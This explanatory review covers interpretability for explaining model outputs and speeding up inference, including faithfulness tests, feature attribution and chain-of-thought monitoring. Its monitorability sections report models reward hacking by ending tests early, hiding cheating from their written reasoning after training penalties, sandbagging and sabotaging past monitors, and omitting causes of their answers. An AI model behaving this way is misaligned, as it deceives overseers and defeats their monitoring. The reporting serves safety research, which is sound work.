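# Interpretability for explaining AI outputs and speeding up inference: the promised uses and the evidence

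## What interpretability is and the two benefits claimed for it

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. It is needed because nobody writes down the method by which a neural network translates a sentence or answers a question. Developers choose an architecture, a body of data and a training procedure, and the procedure then sets billions of numerical weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), a group of nearly thirty researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, observe in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand these mechanisms and almost never do.

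Much of the interest in interpretability comes from concern about safety, but researchers also promise two more everyday benefits. A person who receives an output could learn why the model produced it, and engineers could remove computation the model does not need to get the same output faster and more cheaply.

### From a token to a prediction

Most large language models today are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of near-identical layers. The software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model applies the same operations to every token, so *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the architecture by following a single token.

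The token's first stop is a lookup table, which supplies its embedding: a vector, or list of numbers, 5,120 of them in the mid-sized model LLaMA 2-13B. At this point the vector carries only general information about the token, without regard to the words around it. It becomes the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector to which every later layer adds its result. A layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of applied interpretability, write its work as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step before each block):

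state after attention = state + attention(state)

next state = state after attention + feed-forward(state after attention)

The final vector is therefore the embedding plus the sum of every block's output, and a researcher can ask how much each block contributed to a prediction. But each block's input includes the outputs of earlier blocks, so a contribution that looks negligible in the sum may still matter through its effect on later blocks.

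Information moves between tokens only through attention. Each attention block contains many attention heads working in parallel, and each head uses learned matrices to compute three vectors from a token's state: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, uses the softmax function to turn the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the current token's stream. If Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key, the mix is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. In Beckmann and Queloz's example phrase, "A scared, winged creature", a head at "creature" might give high weight to the two adjectives and copy their content across, making "fly" or "shriek" a more likely next word than "debate". The example is idealized, and real heads often do several jobs at once.

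The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It expands the vector to a larger size, applies a function that suppresses weak responses, and projects it back down. These blocks hold roughly two thirds of a model's weights, and experiments have traced much of the model's recall of facts to them. In Beckmann and Queloz's simplified picture, a strong "Golden Gate Bridge" pattern in the input leads the block to add an "in San Francisco" pattern to its output.

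After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

### Why generating text is costly

Running the model in this way, as opposed to training it, is called inference, and it has two phases with different computational demands. During prompt processing ("prefill"), the model handles all the input tokens in parallel because the whole input is already available. During generation ("decode"), it produces one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it.

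A naive system would reprocess the entire text for every new token. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, reports that generating n tokens this way takes feed-forward work that grows with the square of n and attention work that grows with its cube. Because a token attends only to tokens before it, adding text at the end leaves the keys and values of earlier tokens unchanged, so the system can store them in a key-value cache. The cache holds one key vector and one value vector for every past token, in every layer, for every head that has its own keys and values. With the cache, feed-forward work grows in proportion to n and attention work grows with its square.

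The saving in arithmetic costs memory. The cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number.

LLaMA 2-13B has 40 layers, 40 heads per layer and 128 numbers per head at two bytes each, so a text of 8,192 tokens needs 6.7 gigabytes of memory. The model's weights need 26 gigabytes, so four such texts take up more memory than the weights.

Memory also affects speed, because a chip must fetch weights from memory before it can compute with them. During prompt processing, one fetch serves hundreds or thousands of tokens, so speed depends on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. During generation, one fetch serves only one token per request, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. On Google's TPU v5e chip, by the textbook's calculation, about 240 tokens must share each fetch before arithmetic becomes the limit. Operators get closer to that number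 by batching, which means generating for many users at once. Batched requests share the fetches of weights but not of the cache, because each request has its own cache.

Hardware trends have made the imbalance worse. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Changes in usage have added to the problem, because models that write out long reasoning before they answer generate more tokens, and longer contexts need larger caches. Reading from off-chip memory also uses far more energy than arithmetic. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put one such read at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and an arithmetic operation on the chip at a few picojoules.

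For small batches, How To Scale Your Model reduces all this to a lower bound on the time for one generation step:

time per step ≥ (batch size × cache per request + size of weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

The table shows the formula's theoretical best-case results for LLaMA 2-13B on eight TPU v5e chips with 8,192 tokens of context, first as designed and then with a cache one fifth the size.

| Requests at once | Full cache: time per step | Full cache: tokens per second | One-fifth cache: time per step | One-fifth cache: tokens per second |
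|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 ms | 201 | 4.2 ms | 240 |
| 16 | 20.3 ms | 788 | 7.2 ms | 2,212 |
| 64 | 69.3 ms (exceeds memory) | 923 | 17.0 ms | 3,757 |

Cutting the cache fivefold raises output by a fifth for a single user and nearly triples it for sixteen users at once. The speedup from a saving therefore depends on whether it removes arithmetic, weights or cache, and on how busy the machine is, neither of which can be determined from a count of skipped operations.

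### What interpretability researchers do

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability research into three threads. In the oldest, researchers build models simple enough to read directly, such as small decision trees. After large neural networks displaced those models, a second thread developed in which researchers try to explain why a model made one particular decision, usually by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. In the third, mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a model's internal components to learn how it solves a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers understand a network's decision process to the extent that knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as better control or better design.

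Interpretability researchers often use two techniques, ablation and probing. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component, or replaces its activation (the vector it computes on a given input) with zeros or some neutral value, and records how the output changes. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, switching off 0.13 per cent of the neurons, which were consistently active for particular languages, left the model unable to generate multilingual text. Probing does not change the model. The researcher collects activations from many inputs with known answers, trains a small classifier on them, usually a linear one, and tests whether it can predict the answers from new activations. Researchers have trained such probes to tell sound reasoning steps from faulty ones while the model is still writing.

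Probing and ablation complement each other. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Ablation gives causal evidence that a component matters, but little evidence of what it computes. More recent tools are meant to help describe that computation, such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

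Ablation shows why people expect interpretability research to help both explain a model's outputs and speed up inference. If ablating a component changes the answer, that component belongs in an explanation, and if it changes nothing, the model could perhaps do without the component, at least on inputs like the ones tested.

### The two claims as their proponents put them

The promise of explanation is the older of the two and predates large language models. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, drew up a programme on explainable artificial intelligence in 2015 and funded it from 2017 to 2021. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a programme update, listed questions a user should be able to ask of a system, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?" *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*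 (Gunning and Aha) gave the goal as systems whose decisions end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. This is a demanding standard, because an explanation that raises confidence in a wrong answer fails it. The programme therefore covered interface design and the psychology of explanation as well as the models. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues), a retrospective by the programme's managers, stated much the same aim when the work ended and added that users should be able to manage such systems effectively.

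Sharkey and colleagues extend the promise to mechanistic work. They write that understanding a model's internals could make it easier to obtain the rationales for its outputs. This could help enforce the right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, which they read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as granting. They also describe a dashboard that would show chatbot users, in real time, which internal features are influencing an answer, so that users might notice errors.

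Their claim about speed takes up two sentences and is just as conditional. They say that understanding how a model generates text could speed up inference, for instance by identifying which computation "could be skipped without changing the model's final output". Fifteen months later, Zhang and colleagues claimed that interpretability already makes inference more efficient by exposing redundancy. Engineers can remove tokens, key-value cache entries, layers or attention heads that contribute little. They can also measure which layers tolerate lower numerical precision and quantize those more aggressively, storing their weights or activations with fewer bits.

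### What would count as success

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it seems reasonable to its reader and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, and the promise of explaining outputs depends on faithfulness. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose checking faithfulness by intervention. If an explanation attributes a behaviour to certain components, changing those components should alter the behaviour in the predicted way and leave unrelated behaviour intact.

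Faithfulness is not enough to make an explanation useful. A correct statement that layers 7 and 9 interact is of little use to a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs. Orgad and colleagues therefore ask for evidence from human subjects that they decide better, work faster or rely on outputs more sensibly with the explanation than without it. They also ask for stability, because people can't rely on an explanation that changes with the random seed or a trivial rewording.

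A speed-up is easier to measure than an explanation, but also easier to overstate. A fair comparison has to hold quality equal on more than the task that guided the cuts, since removing a component may leave one skill intact and damage another. It also has to report time or cost on an actual machine. Ma and Patterson warn that high arithmetic throughput on paper does not mean high performance in generation, and Patel and Singh make a related point about skipping. Chips can exploit a regular pattern of zeros, such as two in every group of four weights, with predictable gains. Irregular patterns could save more in theory, but they scatter memory access in ways that general-purpose hardware handles poorly. The step-time formula also implies a difficulty with batching. If one request in a batch of sixteen can skip a layer, the chip must still fetch that layer's weights for the other fifteen.

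The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of hardware. Orgad and colleagues object to testing interpretability methods only against one another, which they call "grading on a curve". For speed, the relevant baselines include general-purpose quantization, which can shrink weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy, and architectures in which several attention heads share one set of keys and values, as in the later LLaMA models. A method that makes an unoptimized model 30 per cent faster may give no further speedup to a model that already uses both.

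Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable when its findings lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. If an engineer deletes layers by trial and error and keeps whichever version still scores well, the model gets faster, but interpretability gets no credit because the engineer used no account of what the layers do. It would get credit if the engineer used a finding about the layers' function to choose which to remove, and blind search did worse for the same effort. Many of the methods that Zhang and colleagues list fall somewhere between these cases, because they rank components by a simple magnitude, such as how much a layer changes the vector passing through it. The speed claim is much easier to confirm if such a ranking counts as interpretability than if interpretability requires a description of what the layer computes. For explanations, the corresponding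 comparison is with what a person could have learned without examining the model's internals, by asking it for its reasons or by changing the prompt and watching the answer.

Sharkey and colleagues conceded in January 2025 that interpretability-based methods did not yet outperform methods that treat the model as a black box. But they argued that a method with comparable performance can still be worth having, because it may combine with its rival or overtake it as understanding improves. The argument has some force for explanation, because looking inside a model might reveal a cause that outside testing would never find. It is weaker for speed, because an operator who pays by the chip-hour gains nothing from a slower method just because it is better understood, and researchers can benchmark whether its savings add to those of the best alternative.

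## Faithful and plausible explanations, and the reasons models give for themselves

The easiest way to learn why a model gave an answer is to ask it. Often this is unnecessary, because many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before their answer. The text usually reads well, but it may be wrong about what produced the answer, in which case it is plausible but not faithful.

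Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness. In one example, developers attach a text generator to a model and train it on human-written explanations. The generator learns to produce reasons that sound human, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to the model's decision. They also imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge takes it for the model's real reasoning and acts on it.

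### Two models with the same answers

Suppose two models add pairs of two-digit numbers. One adds the units, carries if necessary and adds the tens. The other looks up the sum in a table of all 8,100 possible pairs. Their outputs are identical on every input. The explanation "it added the units and carried the one" fits the outputs of both models but is true only of the first.

To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to test new kinds of inputs, such as three-digit numbers, or intervene inside the models, because both give the same answers on the original inputs. Damaging the carrying step would spoil every sum that needs a carry, while damaging one table entry would spoil only one sum. The same problem arises less neatly in language models, since a model may have memorized the answer to a well-known exercise and still write out a derivation.

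The example contradicts an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Researchers who accept this assumption reject any explanation method that gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. But a faithful method should explain the adding model and the table differently, so these researchers would reject it. Jacovi and Goldberg report that the field relies on the assumption but take no position on whether it is true.

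They are firmer that human opinion should play no part in tests of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the reasoning that leads to the right answer doesn't work either, because when the model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation has to include it.

A measurable benefit to users is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, trust the model more in those cases and make better decisions. The highlights would still have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

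### How researchers test faithfulness

If an explanation attributes an output to certain words, researchers commonly test it by deleting those words and checking whether the output changes, or by keeping only those words and checking whether the output stays the same. The test assumes that each part of the input contributes independently, which is often untrue. A film review that contains both "dreadful" and "unwatchable" may get a negative verdict with either word missing, so deleting them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Deletion also produces odd text, which the model may be reacting to.

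Researchers can apply the same idea to a chain of thought by editing it. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into intermediate steps and paraphrased the text. If the answer stays the same after such edits, it probably did not depend on what the text said. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that in these tests, models could reach the correct answer despite early stopping and inserted errors. But the answer can also stay the same because the model detected and corrected an inserted mistake, which means it did use the text. A changed answer shows that the text affects the answer, but not that the text mentions everything that does.

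Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation, then try to predict the output without access to the model. A more demanding version changes the factor that the explanation cites. If low income is given as the reason a model refused a loan, raising the income in the application should change the decision. However, people can often guess a sensible answer without any explanation, so accurate predictions may not show that the explanation helped. Accurate predictions also don't establish the mechanism, since anyone who believes that the lookup table is doing addition will predict all its sums correctly.

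Researchers can also plant a cause by adding something to the prompt. They compare the answers to the original and altered prompts to confirm that the addition changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. The advantage is that they know part of the true explanation in advance. But models vary from run to run, so some answers change by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a filter meant to make estimates from such tests less sensitive to cases that are mostly noise. A more fundamental limit is that the test covers only causes that somebody thought to plant, so a model that reports every planted hint could still omit a bias that nobody suspects.

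All these tests examine models largely from the outside. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Parcalabescu and Frank objected in 2024 that existing tests can be understood as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. Failing a test is still good evidence that an explanation is missing something, but passing is much weaker evidence that the explanation is right.

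Jacovi and Goldberg caution that any explanation short enough to read is an approximation that loses information, so a determined researcher will always find inputs on which it fails. They therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, so that users can tell when an explanation is faithful enough to rely on.

### Planted hints and the chain of thought

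In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a language model can choose an answer because of a superficial cue in the prompt and then justify it on other grounds in its chain of thought. This was early evidence that a chain of thought may not give the actual reasons for a model's answer.

Those experiments predate reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarizes a study in which Chen and colleagues tested whether the newer models' explanations were more faithful. They included a hint about the answer in a question and, when the model switched to the hinted answer, checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in only one case in four on average, as Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports.

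That figure is a share of only the answers that the hint had changed, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of all chains of thought are false. The written steps may also be accurate as far as they go. A model might use those steps to narrow a problem to two options, then use the hint to choose between them. The omission is still serious for a reader who wants to know why the model chose one option over the other, because the hint determined that choice.

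Tests with artificial hints may also be unrepresentative. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses standard benchmarks without planted hints and looks for contradictions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again with the rivers swapped, and give a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. The method finds only biases that lead to contradictions, and it doesn't identify what caused the answer.

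*Lie to Me* describes a further comparison in which three reasoning models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. But the researchers tested only one type of hint, an appeal to the user's own opinion, on one benchmark. Faithfulness also appears to depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single percentage for a model is a poor guide to whether its explanation of any particular answer is faithful.

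Safety researchers often ask the narrower question of whether a reader of the chain of thought can detect a specific property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating. They call this monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability* scores it by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor flags by the share of good cases that it lets through. A monitor that flags nine in ten bad cases and lets through eight in ten good ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. By this measure, reading the chain of thought worked better than watching only what the model did, and longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor.

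Reading a model's reasoning can make cheating much easier to catch. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. In one such hack, the model ended software tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 per cent of these cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95 per cent.

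A monitor can succeed with a partial account, since one incriminating sentence is enough. A person who asks why a model made a decision needs the main causes, including those that look innocent. High monitorability is therefore encouraging for users who want explanations, but it doesn't show that the explanations are correct. *Lie to Me* notes that a model may also appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out a key factor.

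### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

Baker and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers penalize a model for planning to cheat in its chain of thought. The model cheated less but did not stop, and talk of cheating disappeared from its chain of thought. A few months later, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several laboratories warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the opportunity to monitor reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

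Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. Over the same period, terms associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions.

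Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. The rise in hacking features rules out the possibility that the model mentioned cheating less because it cheated less. In Google's comparison run, the process that assigned rewards no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less, although it comes from one small run and one kind of misbehaviour.

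A policy isn't enough to stop developers from training against a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes such accidents at Anthropic. Redwood points out that developers may then see bad behaviour and believe it was unintentional, because the model's misleading reasoning hides the intention. Developers also use the reasoning of existing models to start training new ones, so a later model could partly inherit the habit of misleading reasoning. The reliability of a model's explanation therefore depends on a training history that the reader usually can't inspect.

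### Reasoning that newer models do not write down

Even without penalties, a chain of thought may become less informative if the model gets better at reasoning without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model performs with no chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Performance without a chain of thought rose as base models improved at predicting text, and some architectural changes raised it further. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

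The first of these trends is awkward because developers are trying to improve text prediction at that stage of training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected more evidence for the correlation and called on all the leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain evidence of its own misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so the decline isn't explained only by Astra writing less. Length does matter in some cases, though. Gizmodo quotes a finding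 that just telling the model about a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

Models' control over their reasoning text also rose sharply. In March 2026 OpenAI had described weak control as good news, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. OpenAI also found that control declined with longer thinking and with more training after the initial stage. Six months later Astra scored 60.9 per cent on the measure, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. The November finding that reinforcement learning can increase control is also in tension with the March result. Cheng adds that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had even stronger control, which nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

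When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Those tests don't show how Astra behaves with ordinary users, and OpenAI found it less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card to show that the lower monitorability also appeared in tests without any pressure to evade. This matters for everyday explanations because it concerns reasoning that the model leaves out when nobody has asked it to hide anything.

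Anthropic's evidence is less direct. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test from the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model. The model had to continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage against a research project. The final version continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did so, its outputs failed to match its written reasoning much more often than earlier models' outputs did.

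Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of behavioural tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. A judge model scored whether the internal readouts linked a concrete choice to the model's belief that it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts met that standard, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The figure does not separate cases in which the model also wrote down its suspicion, so it can't be used to measure silent reasoning. It does concern a cause of behaviour that the written reasoning may omit. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

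### When the reasoning has to be written

A good defence of written reasoning is that it is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this in work summarized by METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models. On this view, the planted-hint experiments are an unusually hard test of faithfulness, because following a hint takes so little computation that the model can do it without writing anything down, whereas a long calculation is more likely to need written steps.

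This is because a standard transformer has no internal route from a high layer back to a low one, so the model has to write a token to send a finished intermediate result through all the layers again. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers can provide, intermediate results must pass through the text. Cutting or corrupting that text should then spoil the answer, which can be tested with the editing experiments that Lanham and colleagues used.

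The reply has limits, because the text can be necessary without carrying everything the model uses. A model might need to write out a long medical calculation, yet an irrelevant detail about the patient could still change its final recommendation. People could also misread the information that the text does carry. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may lie mostly in tasks that need little reasoning.

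People want explanations for many of those tasks. A model may be able to sort a job application or flag a payment in a single pass, without needing to write out its reasons. As models improve, they can do more tasks this way. Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which the model applies layers repeatedly before it produces a token. This lets the model take more successive steps without writing, which weakens the constraint on which the reply depends. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the 2025 warning about fragility. Unwritten reasoning may also save time, which gives developers a commercial reason to accept it.

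### What a look inside would have to add

A model's written reasoning is a strong baseline for interpretability methods, because it is easy to obtain, anyone can read it, and on hard problems it often contains much of what the model used. A method that recovers the same steps from the model's activations takes more work and provides a check on the text, but no new explanation. It would be more valuable to find a cause that the text omits.

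The planted-hint experiments can be used to test internal methods. In roughly three quarters of the answers that a hint changed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not mention the hint, though the researchers knew it had influenced the answer. An internal method should detect the influence in those cases and report none when the hint was present but made no difference. A method that only detects the presence of the hint, as a probe does, would fail the second requirement because it would report an influence every time.

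Black-box testing is the other alternative to internal methods. Anyone who suspects that a hint in the prompt influenced an answer can check by deleting it and running the model again, without examining the model's internals. Internal methods have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to suspect, or when the suspected cause is not a piece of the prompt that a tester can remove, such as an internal representation that the model is being tested. They also have a clearer advantage in determining whether a model calculated an answer or looked it up, if the available inputs can't reveal the difference.

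Internal evidence must pass the same tests as any other explanation. A fluent English description of an activation may convince readers without being true, an objection Jacovi and Goldberg raised against text generators in 2020. A judge model's assessment that a readout fits the choice that followed also measures only plausibility. To show that believing it was being tested affected the model's choice, researchers would need to suppress that belief inside the model and see whether the choice changes.

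## Explanations that score the parts of the input

Deleting words can produce an explanation as well as test one. Feature attribution methods assign a number to each part of an input, such as a word, a pixel or an entry in a loan application. The number represents that part's share of the output. These methods don't require knowing how the model works. Some only run the model on altered inputs, and others also use its gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each part changed slightly.

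### Dividing an output between two words

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Researchers apply it to models by treating the parts of the input as the members and the output as the winnings. If the input has n parts, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in set S are present, the share of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

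where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the output when i joins S. The first is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that i makes when someone adds the parts one at a time, taken over every possible order.

A model that scores how favourable a review is might give 0 for an empty text, 2 for "good", −1 for "not" and −2 for "not good". If "good" is added first, it raises the score by 2. If it is added second, it lowers the score from −1 to −2, a change of −1. Its share is the average of these two changes, 0.5. "Not" changes the score by −1 if added first and by −4 if added second, so its share is −2.5. The two shares add up to −2, the score of the full phrase.

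The positive share for "good" is misleading, because "good" lowers the score when "not" is present. Together the words score 3 less than the sum of their separate scores, and Shapley's rule splits this interaction equally, subtracting 1.5 from each word's score. Model B in the table has no interaction and just adds 0.5 for "good" and −2.5 for "not".

| Words kept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
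| none | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 2 | 0.5 |
| "not" | −1 | −2.5 |
| "not good" | −2 | −2 |

Both models produce the same shares for "not good". But deleting "good" raises model A's score to −1 and lowers model B's to −2.5, so a reader who has only the shares can't even predict whether the score will rise or fall.

Researchers can report a separate value for each interaction, but a 100-word text has 4,950 pairs of words and even more groups of three or more. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single parts fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated parts, and proposes scoring groups instead.

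### Choosing what replaces a missing part

An exact Shapley calculation requires running the model on every subset of the input, which means more than a million runs for twenty words. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, therefore approximates the values. Most models also need a value for every entry, so the user has to choose what replaces the ones left out.

*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two common ways to handle missing entries. One averages the output over cases that resemble the input in the remaining entries. An entry the model doesn't use can then receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. The other fills in missing entries without regard to the remaining ones, which avoids that problem but can produce impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

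LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses a simpler approximation. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by removing random words or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the parts' scores. The user chooses what replaces the removed parts and how quickly the weight falls with distance from the original.

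Integrated gradients requires a baseline input b that stands for the absence of information, often a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, adds up the gradients along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero, even if the model recognizes an object by its black markings.

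### Three negative results

Attribution maps for images often look convincing because they highlight the object the model identified. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized them, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

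Maps of the plain gradient changed substantially when the researchers randomized the weights, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, stayed almost the same. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores soon lost any correlation with the original.

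*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results of the randomized-weights test depend on the data. Its experiments used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for a model with randomized weights, so it passed the test. Passing doesn't show that a map is correct, since a map can depend on the weights and still misidentify which parts of the input mattered.

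Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied whether different methods give the same explanation. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about a single prediction. The methods differed on which inputs mattered most, their order or the direction of their effect. Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. In news text, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had almost no correlation (0.001).

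Some of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. On tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair estimates the effect of a small change in the input, while the second estimates the input's contribution relative to a baseline. Practitioners seldom used such differences to resolve disagreements. In 86 per cent of responses to a follow-up survey, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between methods, but the explanations could still be wrong.

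*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves the most general negative result. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, such as functions made of enough straight pieces, and neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these assumptions, inferring the model's behaviour from the scores can be no better than random guessing.

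Suppose, for example, that a lender's model uses only income, and its output is 0 at the baseline income and 10 at an applicant's income. Completeness fixes the score for income at +10, whether the output is still rising at the applicant's income or has peaked and begun to fall. The applicant therefore can't learn from the score whether earning slightly more would help.

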